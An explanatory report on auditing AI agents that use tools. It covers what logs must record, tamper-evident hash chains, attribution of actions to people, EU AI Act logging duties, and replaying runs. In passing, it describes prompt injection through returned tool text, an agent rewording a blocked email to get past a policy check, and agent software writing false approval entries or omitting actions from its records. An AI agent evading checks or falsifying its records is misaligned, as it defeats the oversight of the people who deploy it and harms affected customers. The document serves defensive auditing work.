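# Auditing capacity for AI agents with access to tools and data

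## What does it mean to audit an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools and acting on the results. Companies use agents to write and run code, search databases, answer customers and move money. Auditing an agent means using evidence to determine what it did, whether the rules allowed it, and who was responsible. Accountants and computer security teams have long done similar work on people and ordinary software. Agents add a difficulty because the model chooses each step during the task instead of following steps written in advance. The same instruction can therefore lead to different actions on different days, so an auditor depends on whatever record the surrounding systems kept.

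### How an agent works

The model only produces text, and a program around it turns that text into actions. A person gives an instruction, and the program sends it to the model along with a list of the available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to outside software, such as to query a database or send an email. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or something stops it. A run is everything from the instruction to the last action. The transcript is the record of what the model received and produced during the run, including messages, reasoning, tool calls and results.

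*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it to a customer on behalf of an employee. The next day the customer reports that the email disclosed data it should not have.

Suppose the customer had asked about a parcel and the outside service belonged to a courier. The database query might have returned a second customer with the same name. The courier might have sent back somebody else's address. The returned text might have contained a planted instruction that the model followed, an attack called prompt injection. Or the staff member might have told the agent to include the data. The email looks the same in every case, so reading it reveals very little about the cause.

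A chatbot without tools could have written that email too, but a person would have had to paste in the data and press send. The agent could do both itself because it had permissions, meaning the tools, data and kinds of action that it may use without asking again. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that researches AI risks), sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. The agent used a perception tool to look up the customer and an action tool to send the email, and the disclosure needed both. With the database alone, the agent could have shown the data only to the member of staff. Rating permissions one at a time therefore tends to understate what they allow in combination.

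People also grant permissions without drawing up a list. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI developer Anthropic released in November 2024. Under MCP, a small program called a server offers one or more tools to any compatible agent. According to documentation quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, a server on a person's own machine "runs with your user account permissions". An agent that an employee sets up this way can in principle open whatever the employee can.

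### Before, during and after the action

The company in the example could have checked the email at several points. One is approval, where a person sees the proposed tool call before it runs and allows or refuses it. A refusal prevents any harm the email would have done to the customer. But the reviewer sees only a draft, and may have to open the customer records to judge whether the data in it belong there. Approval of the email also comes too late to prevent anything the agent did earlier in the run. If the agent's query to the courier contained the customer's phone number, the courier already has it.

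Human approval seems to become less common as the work gets longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents through the company's public API. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default. Newer users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

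Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%), neither of which shows that they were looking for violations.

Monitoring takes place during the run. A person or an automated monitor (software that checks agent actions, often another AI model) follows the tool calls as they happen. If every call has to pass through the monitor, it can hold an email until somebody decides whether to send it. If the monitor only reads a copy of the log and raises alerts, the email has already gone, but the alerts shorten the detection delay, which is the time between a violation and its discovery by someone able to act on it. The opinion piece *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It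 Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Stopping an agent at that point limits further exposure but does nothing about the data already exposed.

An audit afterwards cannot recall the email either, but it can establish which step introduced the data, whether other customers received similar emails, and which permission or instruction needs to change. It may also find violations that the approver and the monitor both missed. All of this depends on records kept before the incident because, as Nian and colleagues point out, an investigator cannot add fields that the system never captured. They also describe scanning the agent's code and configuration before deployment. In the email case, a scan could have revealed that the sending tool kept no structured log, but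 not that this particular email would go out.

Blocking and auditing compete for money less than they first appear to, because a system that blocks calls can also write the record that a later audit needs. A company with a limited budget might still pay for blocking first and leave auditing for later. From the customer's side, this looks right for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the sampled calls, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Its own model, Claude, classified the calls from their context. Nian and colleagues argue that even with blocking, somebody still has to explain the blocked action, trace the allowed one and find out who overrode a refusal.

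### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that much of the writing on agents uses loosely. Accountability is the goal, and a system reaches it when an auditor can tell whether it broke any rules and, if so, who should answer for that. A system has auditability if it creates and keeps enough reliable evidence, and makes it available, for an auditor to reach those conclusions. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility.

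The distinction matters because a company can have one without the others. It might store a complete and protected record of every run that nobody ever opens, so the agent is auditable but no auditing takes place. Or it might assign five people to the customer's complaint and find that the log records the time of the database query but not its result. Those people are auditing, but they will probably not reach a verdict, and hiring more of them would not help.

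Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which they break into five conditions, ranging from whether the record contains the action to whether anyone could have altered the record. The claim follows almost directly from their definitions. A court could still hold the company liable for the email without knowing which step went wrong, and many people would call that accountability too. But the company would not learn from liability alone how to prevent the next disclosure.

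The researchers also state that such questions cannot be answered with confidence for most agent systems deployed today, but this claim has less support. Their evidence comes from open-source projects and tools they built themselves, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system. Commercial deployments may have better internal records than public code suggests.

### Who can review, and what they can see

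The user, here the staff member, normally sees the conversation, any requests for approval and the final answer, while the customer who complained has only the email.

The deploying organisation is usually in the best position to audit the agent. It can hold the database and mail server logs, the policy that the email may have broken, and the transcript, if somebody chose to store it. It will not normally have the courier's log.

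A model developer has a limited view of what its customers' agents do. Anthropic receives customers' requests one by one and cannot reliably group them into sessions, so it can examine a single tool call but not the combined effect of several. It often cannot tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, and it cannot observe a customer's staff reviewing the output later. Its estimate that 73% of tool calls have a human in the loop is therefore based on what is visible in each request. Anthropic can, however, follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product.

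A regulator normally sees nothing of an individual run until it asks for records or somebody reports an incident. But it can still track which agent tools developers publish, including tools that make payments, as the UK AI Security Institute does with the Bank of England. This gives early notice of what agents might be able to do. Stein says the tracking covers neither private tools nor the calls that agents actually make.

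Outside auditors see what the client gives them and what developers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the technical and safety features of 30 widely used agents. It notes that even basic questions lack clear answers, such as who develops the most consequential agents and where organisations deploy them.

The evidence about a single email from an agent may be split among four or five parties. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the same problem at a bank whose agents check identities and pull credit histories for new clients. The data are spread across companies that do not share them. Nian and colleagues note that copying can also leave gaps. If staff forward the agent's email into a ticketing system that strips out the technical details, later investigators start with incomplete evidence.

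### Audit capacity as a balance

Audit capacity is the amount of agent activity that the available people can review to a stated standard in a given time, using the tools and access they have. The standard matters because one reviewer may be able to skim hundreds of outgoing emails in a day, but far fewer if they have to compare each one with the customer database.

Demand for review grows with the number of runs, their length, and the harm that the agent's permissions allow. Twice as many runs, each twice as long, make four times as much to read. Greater potential harm calls for a stricter standard of review, so a company can reasonably spot-check an agent that summarises meeting notes but will want something stricter for one that checks loan applications.

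The supply of auditing capacity consists of reviewers, automated monitors, usable records and access to those records, and more of one does little to make up for a lack of another. Srikumar and Nguyen find that several of these are strained at once. Storing every model call and reasoning step becomes impractically expensive, monitors add computing costs, and alerts still need people who know the field well enough to tell a defensible decision about a client from a discriminatory one. Calculating how many staff are needed also requires the rates of violations and false alerts.

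In public data on Claude Code, the median turn (the time from when the agent starts working until it stops) lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Anthropic reports that the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. Most turns therefore took no longer to review than before, but a small number had become much longer.

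### The rise in action tools

To show that agents are allowed to do more than before, writers often cite Stein's finding that the share of action tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers and used an AI model to label each as perception, reasoning or action. Human checkers agreed with the labels 81% of the time.

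The percentages are shares of monthly downloads. Of the tools that developers had published, only 36% were action tools, and about half could only read. Srikumar and Nguyen repeat the two percentages without mentioning downloads, which makes it easy to take them for shares of the tools in existence, or of the actions agents perform. (The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, gives the starting value as 24% in a chart caption. The paper has 27% throughout.)

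Downloads are a rough stand-in for use. Stein could match download data from the two main public registries for Python and JavaScript packages to 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth. The data count installations, so a server that an agent calls a thousand times a day may count once. They leave out servers that run remotely and ready-made connectors from chatbot companies. Each installation is also treated as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has eight action tools and two perception tools, each download adds eight to the action count and two to the perception count, even if the agent only reads. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run in routine production.

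Even with those limits, the direction of the change seems fairly secure. The action share rose more among servers from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million. Over the same months, the number of servers able to make payments increased from 47 to 1,578. These figures are consistent with Anthropic's finding that very few calls are irreversible, since editing a file counts as an action but can usually be undone.

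The kind of action tool also matters to auditors. Stein attributes most of the rise to general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. If a tool only transfers cryptocurrency, a reviewer can tell roughly what happened from its name in the log. But an agent can use a browser tool to fetch a needed file or to download malware, and the log entry may look much the same for both. If the agent in the example had sent its email through a webmail page, the reviewer would have to infer from a series of clicks that it had sent one.

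## What must a log record for an action to be auditable?

A log can contain an entry for every action, such as each click in an agent's browser tool, and still be of little use to an auditor. Nian and colleagues base their five conditions for auditability on the verdict an auditor has to reach, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). In this notation, s is the action, c its context, ν the finding that it complied with or violated a policy, r whoever was responsible, and σ the protection on the evidence. Each condition supplies one of these items.

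### The five conditions in the email case

Action recoverability means that an auditor can reconstruct what the agent did. Its main metric, the action coverage rate, is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the log. Suppose the run behind the disputed email had four such actions: the agent queried the customer database, queried the courier, obtained approval from a member of staff and sent the email. If the log lacks the approval, the rate is 3/4, or 0.75. A companion metric, record fidelity, is the share of necessary fields that an entry contains, averaged across the logged actions. Suppose each entry needs a tool name, the arguments, the result and a time. The email's entry has all four, while the entries for the two queries have only a name and a time. Fidelity is then (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.67.

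Those scores look tolerable, but this log cannot settle the customer's complaint without the results of the two queries, which the auditor needs most. The average doesn't reflect their importance because it gives every field the same weight. The coverage rate also requires a separate count of the actions that took place. If the company counts them from the log itself, the rate will always be 100%.

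Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of a run's phases that the log reveals. In one version of the email case, Nian and colleagues have the agent try to send a different email first. A policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the text, and a person approves the second version. A log with only the database query and the final email would make this run look problem-free, when the agent may have reworded the email to get round the check. That log covers two of five phases (the query, the first attempt, the rewriting, the approval and the sending), so its coverage is 0.4. Because a missing phase could be one step or a thousand, a second metric, gap burden, adds up the steps or the time in the missing phases. Neither metric distinguishes a phase that never happened from one that nobody logged. The researchers suggest that systems may need to mark the start and end of each phase, but they leave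 the problem open.

Policy checkability means that the record contains enough information to decide whether an action complied with the rules. The structural policy decidability rate is the share of rules for which it does. Suppose the company has three rules for its agent: it may send at most 20 emails an hour, a person must approve each email first, and it may not give customers' phone numbers to the courier. The log described above contains no approvals and no arguments for the courier query, so an auditor can check only the hourly limit, and the rate is 1/3. Nian and colleagues also measure audit detection latency, the time from a violation until the record is sufficient to establish it. This can be much shorter than the detection delay. The log might contain proof of the violation within a second, while nobody looks at it until the customer complains the next day.

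These metrics cover only structural rules, which a program can check against the log's fields. They don't cover the complaint's central rule, that an email must not disclose another person's data. Nian and colleagues list a nearly identical rule as an open problem. A good log contains both the email and the database result, but a reviewer still has to compare them and judge whether the email broke the rule. A company could therefore score 100% on checkability and have most of its difficult review work left to do.

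To attribute responsibility for an action, an auditor needs a chain from the component that carried it out back to the person who asked for it. For the email, the chain runs from the mail tool to the agent to the member of staff. Attribution completeness is the share of policy-relevant actions for which the auditor can recover the whole chain. If the log identifies the tool and the agent but not which of 30 employees gave the instruction, the email doesn't count toward that share. It would count as two out of three links toward attribution chain depth, which is the average number of links recovered. The chain gets longer when one agent hands a task to another, which then picks a third-party add-on. A log of only the last call would omit who started the task and how the add-on came to be used.

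The last condition is evidence integrity, which the researchers score on a four-level scale. They call it foundational because the other four scores mean little if somebody could have altered the log unnoticed.

A run counts as auditable when seven of these metrics reach thresholds that each organisation sets for itself. The paper gives no guidance on where to set them. A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier's statement that its agent is "auditable" unless the supplier also states the thresholds it used.

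### What one missing field does

Nian and colleagues state as a proposition that more log entries do not make up for a missing field. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires. If some field in F is missing from the log for every step that could bear on the rule, the outcome is ⊥, meaning undecidable from the record. The proof is that deciding the rule requires every field in F, and the entries taken together do not contain them all.

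To check the rule that the email tool needs prior approval, an auditor must know that the agent called the tool, when it did so, whether a person approved that call, and when they did. Suppose the log has columns for the run, tool, arguments, result and time, and holds 10,000 emails from the past year. The auditor can establish what the agent sent and when, but not whether anyone approved any of the emails. The auditor also cannot check other rules about approvals, such as a rule that a manager must approve refunds above a limit, or that staff may not approve their own requests. Another year of the same log would not change this. The company could add an approval column, but that would help only with future emails. It might also find old approvals somewhere else, such as in staff chat messages, which would then become part of the record.

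The researchers say this is not a deep result. For audit capacity, it means that a log column that takes very little work to add at the design stage can determine whether a rule can be checked at all.

An empty approval field, unlike a missing column, can be evidence that nobody approved an action, but only if the log is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. The firm's policy requires each email with an attachment to match a permission that a signed-in person approved beforehand, and an authorisation server, separate from the agent, keeps those permissions. For one email, the server's log contains no matching permission. This contradicts the claim, provided that the log is complete for the period in which somebody could have given permission. For another email, the firm lost the relevant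 hour of the server's log in a storage migration, so the verdict is undecidable. Under Zhao's sensible rule, one proven exception refutes the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that the records captured every email and that each one complied.

For the email that contradicts the claim, the agent's chat interface had logged a confirmation under a user's account, so a simple approval column would have contained a "yes". But the software whose conduct is in dispute wrote that entry, and the entry does not establish that anyone approved this recipient and attachment. A stronger approval field would come from a separate system and hold the approver's identity, the time and a fingerprint of exactly what they approved. Even then, as Zhao notes, the auditor cannot tell what the approver understood.

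Draft standards do not yet close such gaps. Zhao compared several that were current in September 2026. One, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet), lists seven minimum fields for auditing agents, including the action the agent requested but not arguments such as the recipient. A company that logged only these fields could show that its agent had sent an email, but not to whom. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, does ask for the arguments.

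### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Nian and colleagues' lowest level of integrity is "none", meaning an ordinary database table that an administrator can edit without leaving a trace. An append-only log accepts new entries and prevents anyone from deleting or reordering old ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the content of each entry stays the same. A hash-chained log links the entries mathematically. A signed log adds digital signatures, which outsiders can check.

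A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a change of one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, use a simple layout in which each entry stores the previous entry's hash along with its own, and computes its own from its content and the previous hash together. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. With invented codes of four characters (real ones usually have 64), part of the email run might look like this:

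| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, agent queries customer database | GENESIS | 7a1c |
| 2 | 10:03, member of staff refuses the email | 7a1c | e04b |
| 3 | 10:04, agent sends the email | e04b | 93d5 |

After the complaint, somebody changes "refuses" to "approves" in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes that entry's hash now gets, say, 5b2f, which does not match the stored e04b. The culprit could replace e04b with 5b2f in entry 2, but entry 3 still has e04b as its previous hash. Correcting that changes entry 3's own hash from 93d5 to something else. The culprit can keep recomputing hashes to the end of the log, even through three million entries with a fast computer, and produce a chain with no internal contradictions. The auditor can expose this only with a copy of 93d5 made before the edit and kept where the culprit could not reach it. *aiAuthZ* (2026),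 which describes an authorisation service that runs separately from the agent, states that its own log has the same limit, since only such an outside copy, or anchor, reveals that a privileged user has rewritten the whole table.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested tamper detection on an artificial log of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions, including the last two. The hash chain alone exposed the change at nine positions but missed the one at the final entry, because no later entry refers to it. Somebody covering up a mistake often wants to remove the most recent action. Sealing every 100 events under a combined hash exposed changes to the final entry too. They also created two rival versions of the log, as a company might to show one to a customer and another to a regulator. Each version passed every internal check,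 and only a comparison with anchors exposed the second one.

A signature proves that the holder of a secret key signed the entry. Nian and colleagues place signed logs at the top of their scale because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. That ranking is too generous if the company keeps the key on its own server, where an insider could rewrite the log and sign it again. The scale leaves out who holds the keys and the anchors, which may matter more in a dispute between the company and its customer than the choice between levels two and three. Signing an old log also helps little because, as the researchers point out, the guarantee covers only the time after the signing.

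### Entries that were false or missing from the start

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable, but it doesn't ensure that the entries are true or complete. If the agent's program logs "approved" without having asked anyone, the false entry stays in the chain. If the program sends an email by a route that bypasses the recorder, the chain has no gap because no entry was ever written. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals and add that nobody can trust entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine.

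The remedy is a second record kept by a different system. Zhao's firm has a mail gateway that every external email must pass through, and the gateway computes its own fingerprint of each attachment. The auditor compares the two logs to find deliveries that the agent's log omits and emails it lists that never reached the gateway, which may be invented. In the customer's case, the company could make the same comparison using its ordinary mail server log. The comparison still cannot reveal an action missing from both logs, such as a message typed into a webmail page that the company's gateway does not handle.

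*Hearsay* (2026) extends this approach to the whole run. It assumes that the program around the model may be an adversary that omits, invents or alters what it records. A separate process, outside that program's control, keeps a ledger of every request to the model and every reply. The ledger is hash-chained and timestamped by a public service. Two checks compare it with the program's own record, exposing omissions (entries only in the ledger) and fabrications (entries only in the record) without relying on a reader's judgement.

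But much of such a ledger is the agent's own words. If the agent wrote "I have confirmed the customer's address", the ledger proves only that it wrote this, and the auditor would need the database's log to find out whether it had confirmed the address.

### Agents that act under a person's name

Logs often attribute an agent's actions to its user. When a person signs in, the system issues a token, a digital credential that programs present with each request. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* explains that an agent working for that person may use the same kind of token, so the service that receives the request records it as the user's. The same happens when an agent tool runs with the permissions of an employee's computer account.

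Suppose the customer database logged 300 queries under one employee's name on the day of the email. The auditor cannot tell which queries the employee typed and which the agent made. The employee might take the blame for a lookup she never requested, or blame the agent for one of her own. On Nian and colleagues' metrics, the chain breaks at the start, however detailed the rest of each entry is.

The usual fix is to give the agent its own identity and record whom it is acting for. An identifier for the run, copied into every system the agent uses, then lets an auditor match entries in the database log with entries in the mail log. Auth0 also describes a flow in which the agent requests permission, the user gets a phone notification, and the agent receives a usable token only if the user agrees. This flow logs both the request and the decision. Auth0 sells the products that do all this, so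 its article is better evidence for the problem than for how well the fix works.

Delegation between companies is harder to audit. Bindschaedler and colleagues' format has fields for the agent that requested the work, the matching entry in that agent's log, and the authority it passed on. If the company's agent asks the courier's agent for an address, both firms would have to keep compatible records, and the auditor would need access to both sets. Nian and colleagues list joining such partial records, without any one party holding the whole, as an unsolved problem.

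### How far do real systems meet the conditions?

Direct measurements are lacking, so Nian and colleagues use a proxy, a scan for security faults in the public code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan reported 617 findings, classed 269 as critical and put 134 in its highest band of confidence. In 64% of them, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The researchers argue that a system with such basic faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a tool that accepts unchecked input could still log every call in full, and security does not guarantee that a tool logs anything.

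The 617 findings may include many false positives. When the team ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automated sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges. That rate may not apply to the six projects, but it is a reason to treat their findings as leads to follow up.

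Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, searched the 200 source files of ZeroClaw, another open-source agent framework, for code that deals with approvals, logging and similar concerns. ZeroClaw had no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. Code for human approval appeared in 17 files, only one of which was in the module meant for it. Ordinary logging calls in 68 files bypassed the framework's shared system for reporting events. When approval code is scattered like this, each piece of it has to write its own record, and if a programmer forgets to add one, some approvals will be missing from the log. Yu examined a single framework to demonstrate a design method, so the case does not establish how common the problem is. It does suggest that growth alone does not fix the problem, because the share of files with logging code hardly changed while the project more than doubled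 in size.

Aegis, a gate built by members of Nian and colleagues' group, is evidence that better records are feasible. It intercepts each tool call before execution, scans the arguments, applies the organisation's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the call and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would not notice this delay because the model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

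In the same evaluation, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Even if the attacks had been a random sample of real ones, blocking all 48 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, and attackers who know the gate will look for whatever it misses. The timing result is better supported than the blocking result. The records also identify only the immediate executor and the session, so the chain back to the person who gave the instruction is incomplete.

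An auditor may still be able to recover a little information when the logs are gone. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the matching keys can estimate which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, accuracy fell to 21–24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, but the alternatives' much lower scores suggest that the test was stricter than a simple count of correct guesses. In the email case, the method might indicate which agent wrote the sentence with the wrong address. It could not identify which database row the address came from, and it works only if somebody installed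 it before the run.

### Storage and privacy

Protecting a log takes very little computing time. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports 22.42 microseconds per event for hash-chained recording, compared with 0.24 for adding the event to a list in memory. At the slower speed, one processor core can still record about 44,600 events a second. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event for their full system, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. At 512 bytes each, the roughly one million tool calls in Anthropic's sample would take up about half a gigabyte.

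Anchors are also cheap if the company chooses the right blockchain. The team calculates that anchoring 100,000 events in groups of 100 costs $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. They concede that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits. A company and its auditor may not need a blockchain either if they already trust each other's choice of timestamping service.

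Content takes up most of the space. The 512 bytes come from small artificial events, while a single real tool result can be a long document. Requests to the model are even larger, because the program usually resends the whole conversation at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 2 kilobytes, the finished transcript is 200 kilobytes, but full copies of all 100 requests total about 10 megabytes, or 50 times as much. This helps explain why Srikumar and Nguyen found that storing every model call becomes impractically expensive. Saving only what is new at each step avoids most of the expense, but reconstructing what the model received then takes some work.

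A well-structured log can also save reviewers time. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' staged incidents, a text search for a particular safety check returned 79 matches in a plain log, only one of them relevant, while a search on structured fields returned just the relevant one. The researchers designed both the incidents and the queries, so a real investigation would probably gain less.

Full logging is harder to reconcile with privacy than with cost. A log that includes the result of every database query gradually becomes a second copy of the customer database that could also leak. European data protection law requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need. One compromise is to keep hashes of the content in the chain and store the encrypted content elsewhere. The service in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content after a set period, and the chain can still be verified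 because it covers hashes of the content and the decisions taken. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can open only those three. They do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the law on erasure.

This approach protects the customer's data but weakens the audit. After erasure, the company can still prove that the agent sent an email at 10:04 and that the rules allowed it, but if the customer then complains, it cannot establish whether the email contained somebody else's address. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and do not claim to know which privacy techniques leave enough evidence for an audit.

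Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log because it varies between model versions, it may contain confidential material, and contracts sometimes forbid logging it. Instead, they record the sources the agent consulted. For the email, those sources would probably be enough to find a planted instruction, but they would be less help in working out why the agent included an address that nobody had asked for.

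### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as assessing creditworthiness or selecting job applicants (Annex III), and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I). An agent that evaluates loan applicants would therefore count as high-risk, but the agent that answers a parcel inquiry normally would not.

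Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation by the organisation that uses it. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the period of each use and the people who verified the result. Zhao observes that, for everything else, the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, it also does not prescribe hash chains or signatures.

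Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs it generates automatically. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. A bank that rents an agent from a software company may control few of the logs and would need a contract to obtain the rest.

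The original Act would have applied these duties from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. Zhao gives the current dates for Article 12 as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and Articles 19 and 26(6) follow the same timetable. Until then, these three articles don't require anyone to keep an agent's logs, although other laws may. Once they apply, keeping logs for six months will be enough for prompt complaints, but a rejected loan applicant who discovers a pattern of discrimination a year later may find that the bank has lawfully deleted the evidence.

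## What can replaying a run establish?

After the customer's complaint, the company can read its log of the email run, but it may also want to replay the run, which means re-executing all or part of it to examine it. The term covers procedures that answer different questions. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agent runs, distinguishes sending recorded inputs to a live model from reconstructing a run from sealed evidence. It promises identical results only when the system uses stored replies instead of calling the model. *PACE* (2026), a design for enforcing agents' permissions, likewise classifies new model calls as a "non-deterministic replication".

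An investigator can read the record in order without executing anything. In a stored replay, the agent's program runs again, but it receives the saved model replies and tool results instead of calling the model or the tools. In a fresh run, the model generates a new reply at a saved point, and the agent continues from there. Investigators usually need many fresh runs, because each may end differently.

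| Procedure | What somebody must have saved | Main costs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Actions, results, times and approvals | Reviewers' time | What happened? |
| Stored replay | Every model reply, tool result and other outside input, plus the program's code and settings | Recording all the inputs; very little computing | Did the surrounding software behave as logged? |
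| Fresh runs | The whole conversation up to the chosen point, the model version and settings, and the state of databases and files | New model calls, a safe copy of the tools, and judging each outcome | How often would the agent do it again? |

Reading a log may be enough to find where another customer's address entered the run, but the same log can lack information needed for a fresh run. If it leaves out reasoning that was part of the original conversation, as Bindschaedler and colleagues' log would, the fresh run starts from a different conversation.

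### Stored replay tests the software around the model

The program that passes messages to and from the model may also shorten long documents, retry failed calls or combine several results into one. Suppose it merged the records of two customers with the same name before the model received them. The model would then have written a reasonable email from bad input, and a stored replay would let a developer watch the merge happen again.

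*Repair or Resample?*, a study of debugging in systems of several agents, sets out *Repair or Resample?* (2026)|four conditions for this to work.

To reproduce a run, a replay must use the same task, code and settings, and the program must behave identically when it receives identical inputs. The recording must include every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. The replay must also check that each request matches the original before it serves the stored reply. The model doesn't need to be deterministic, because the replay doesn't call it.

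Programs often break the second condition by accident, for instance by reading the clock. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a permissive replay mode that tolerates such a read and a strict mode that fails and identifies the event responsible.

In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) measured how much time and storage this kind of recording takes. Chronicle saves the input and output whenever an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Each recording took a median of 23 microseconds, which is negligible beside a model call of several hundred milliseconds, and at most 1.44 kilobytes. Twenty replays of six recorded incidents produced no differences and made no model calls. However, the incidents had only three steps each, and simulated models had produced the original replies. Chronicle has not been tested on long runs with retries and parallel tool calls, and it does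 not yet capture parallel calls.

Chronicle can also replay part of a run from the record while new code handles the rest. In one incident, a trading tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was to sell about $1,000 of stock. Chawla and Koul fed the model's recorded mistake to a corrected tool, which blocked the sale. Their tests failed the faulty code and passed the corrected code in all six incidents. They then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, and the tests caught 51. None of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through, but no test built from these recordings could detect 110 of them. A recorded incident therefore tests a safeguard only against the input that caused that incident.

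*Faramesh* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, can similarly re-check old decisions by applying a new policy to past requests, without running the model or repeating the actions. A company could use this to count how many of last year's emails a stricter rule would have blocked.

A successful stored replay does not show that the stored inputs were true, and neither does an intact hash chain. *Proof of Execution* (2026) limits its guarantee to consistency with the recorded context.

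### Why fresh runs diverge

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and usually draws one at random, so two runs from the same point can differ at any token. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model always choose the most probable token, but in practice this doesn't guarantee the same answer every time.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that one model, given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, produced 80 different answers even at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

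The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result, 1,004, to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of a calculation, which occasionally changes which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen.

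One changed token can alter everything after it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, compared answers that a model produced in changing batches with answers it produced one at a time. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most had almost no tokens in common with the one produced alone at the same positions. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, the choice of parts can also depend on what else is in the batch, including other users' requests (*DiFR*, 2025). For an agent, the changed token could be a digit in a customer number, and the next database query would then return a different customer's data.

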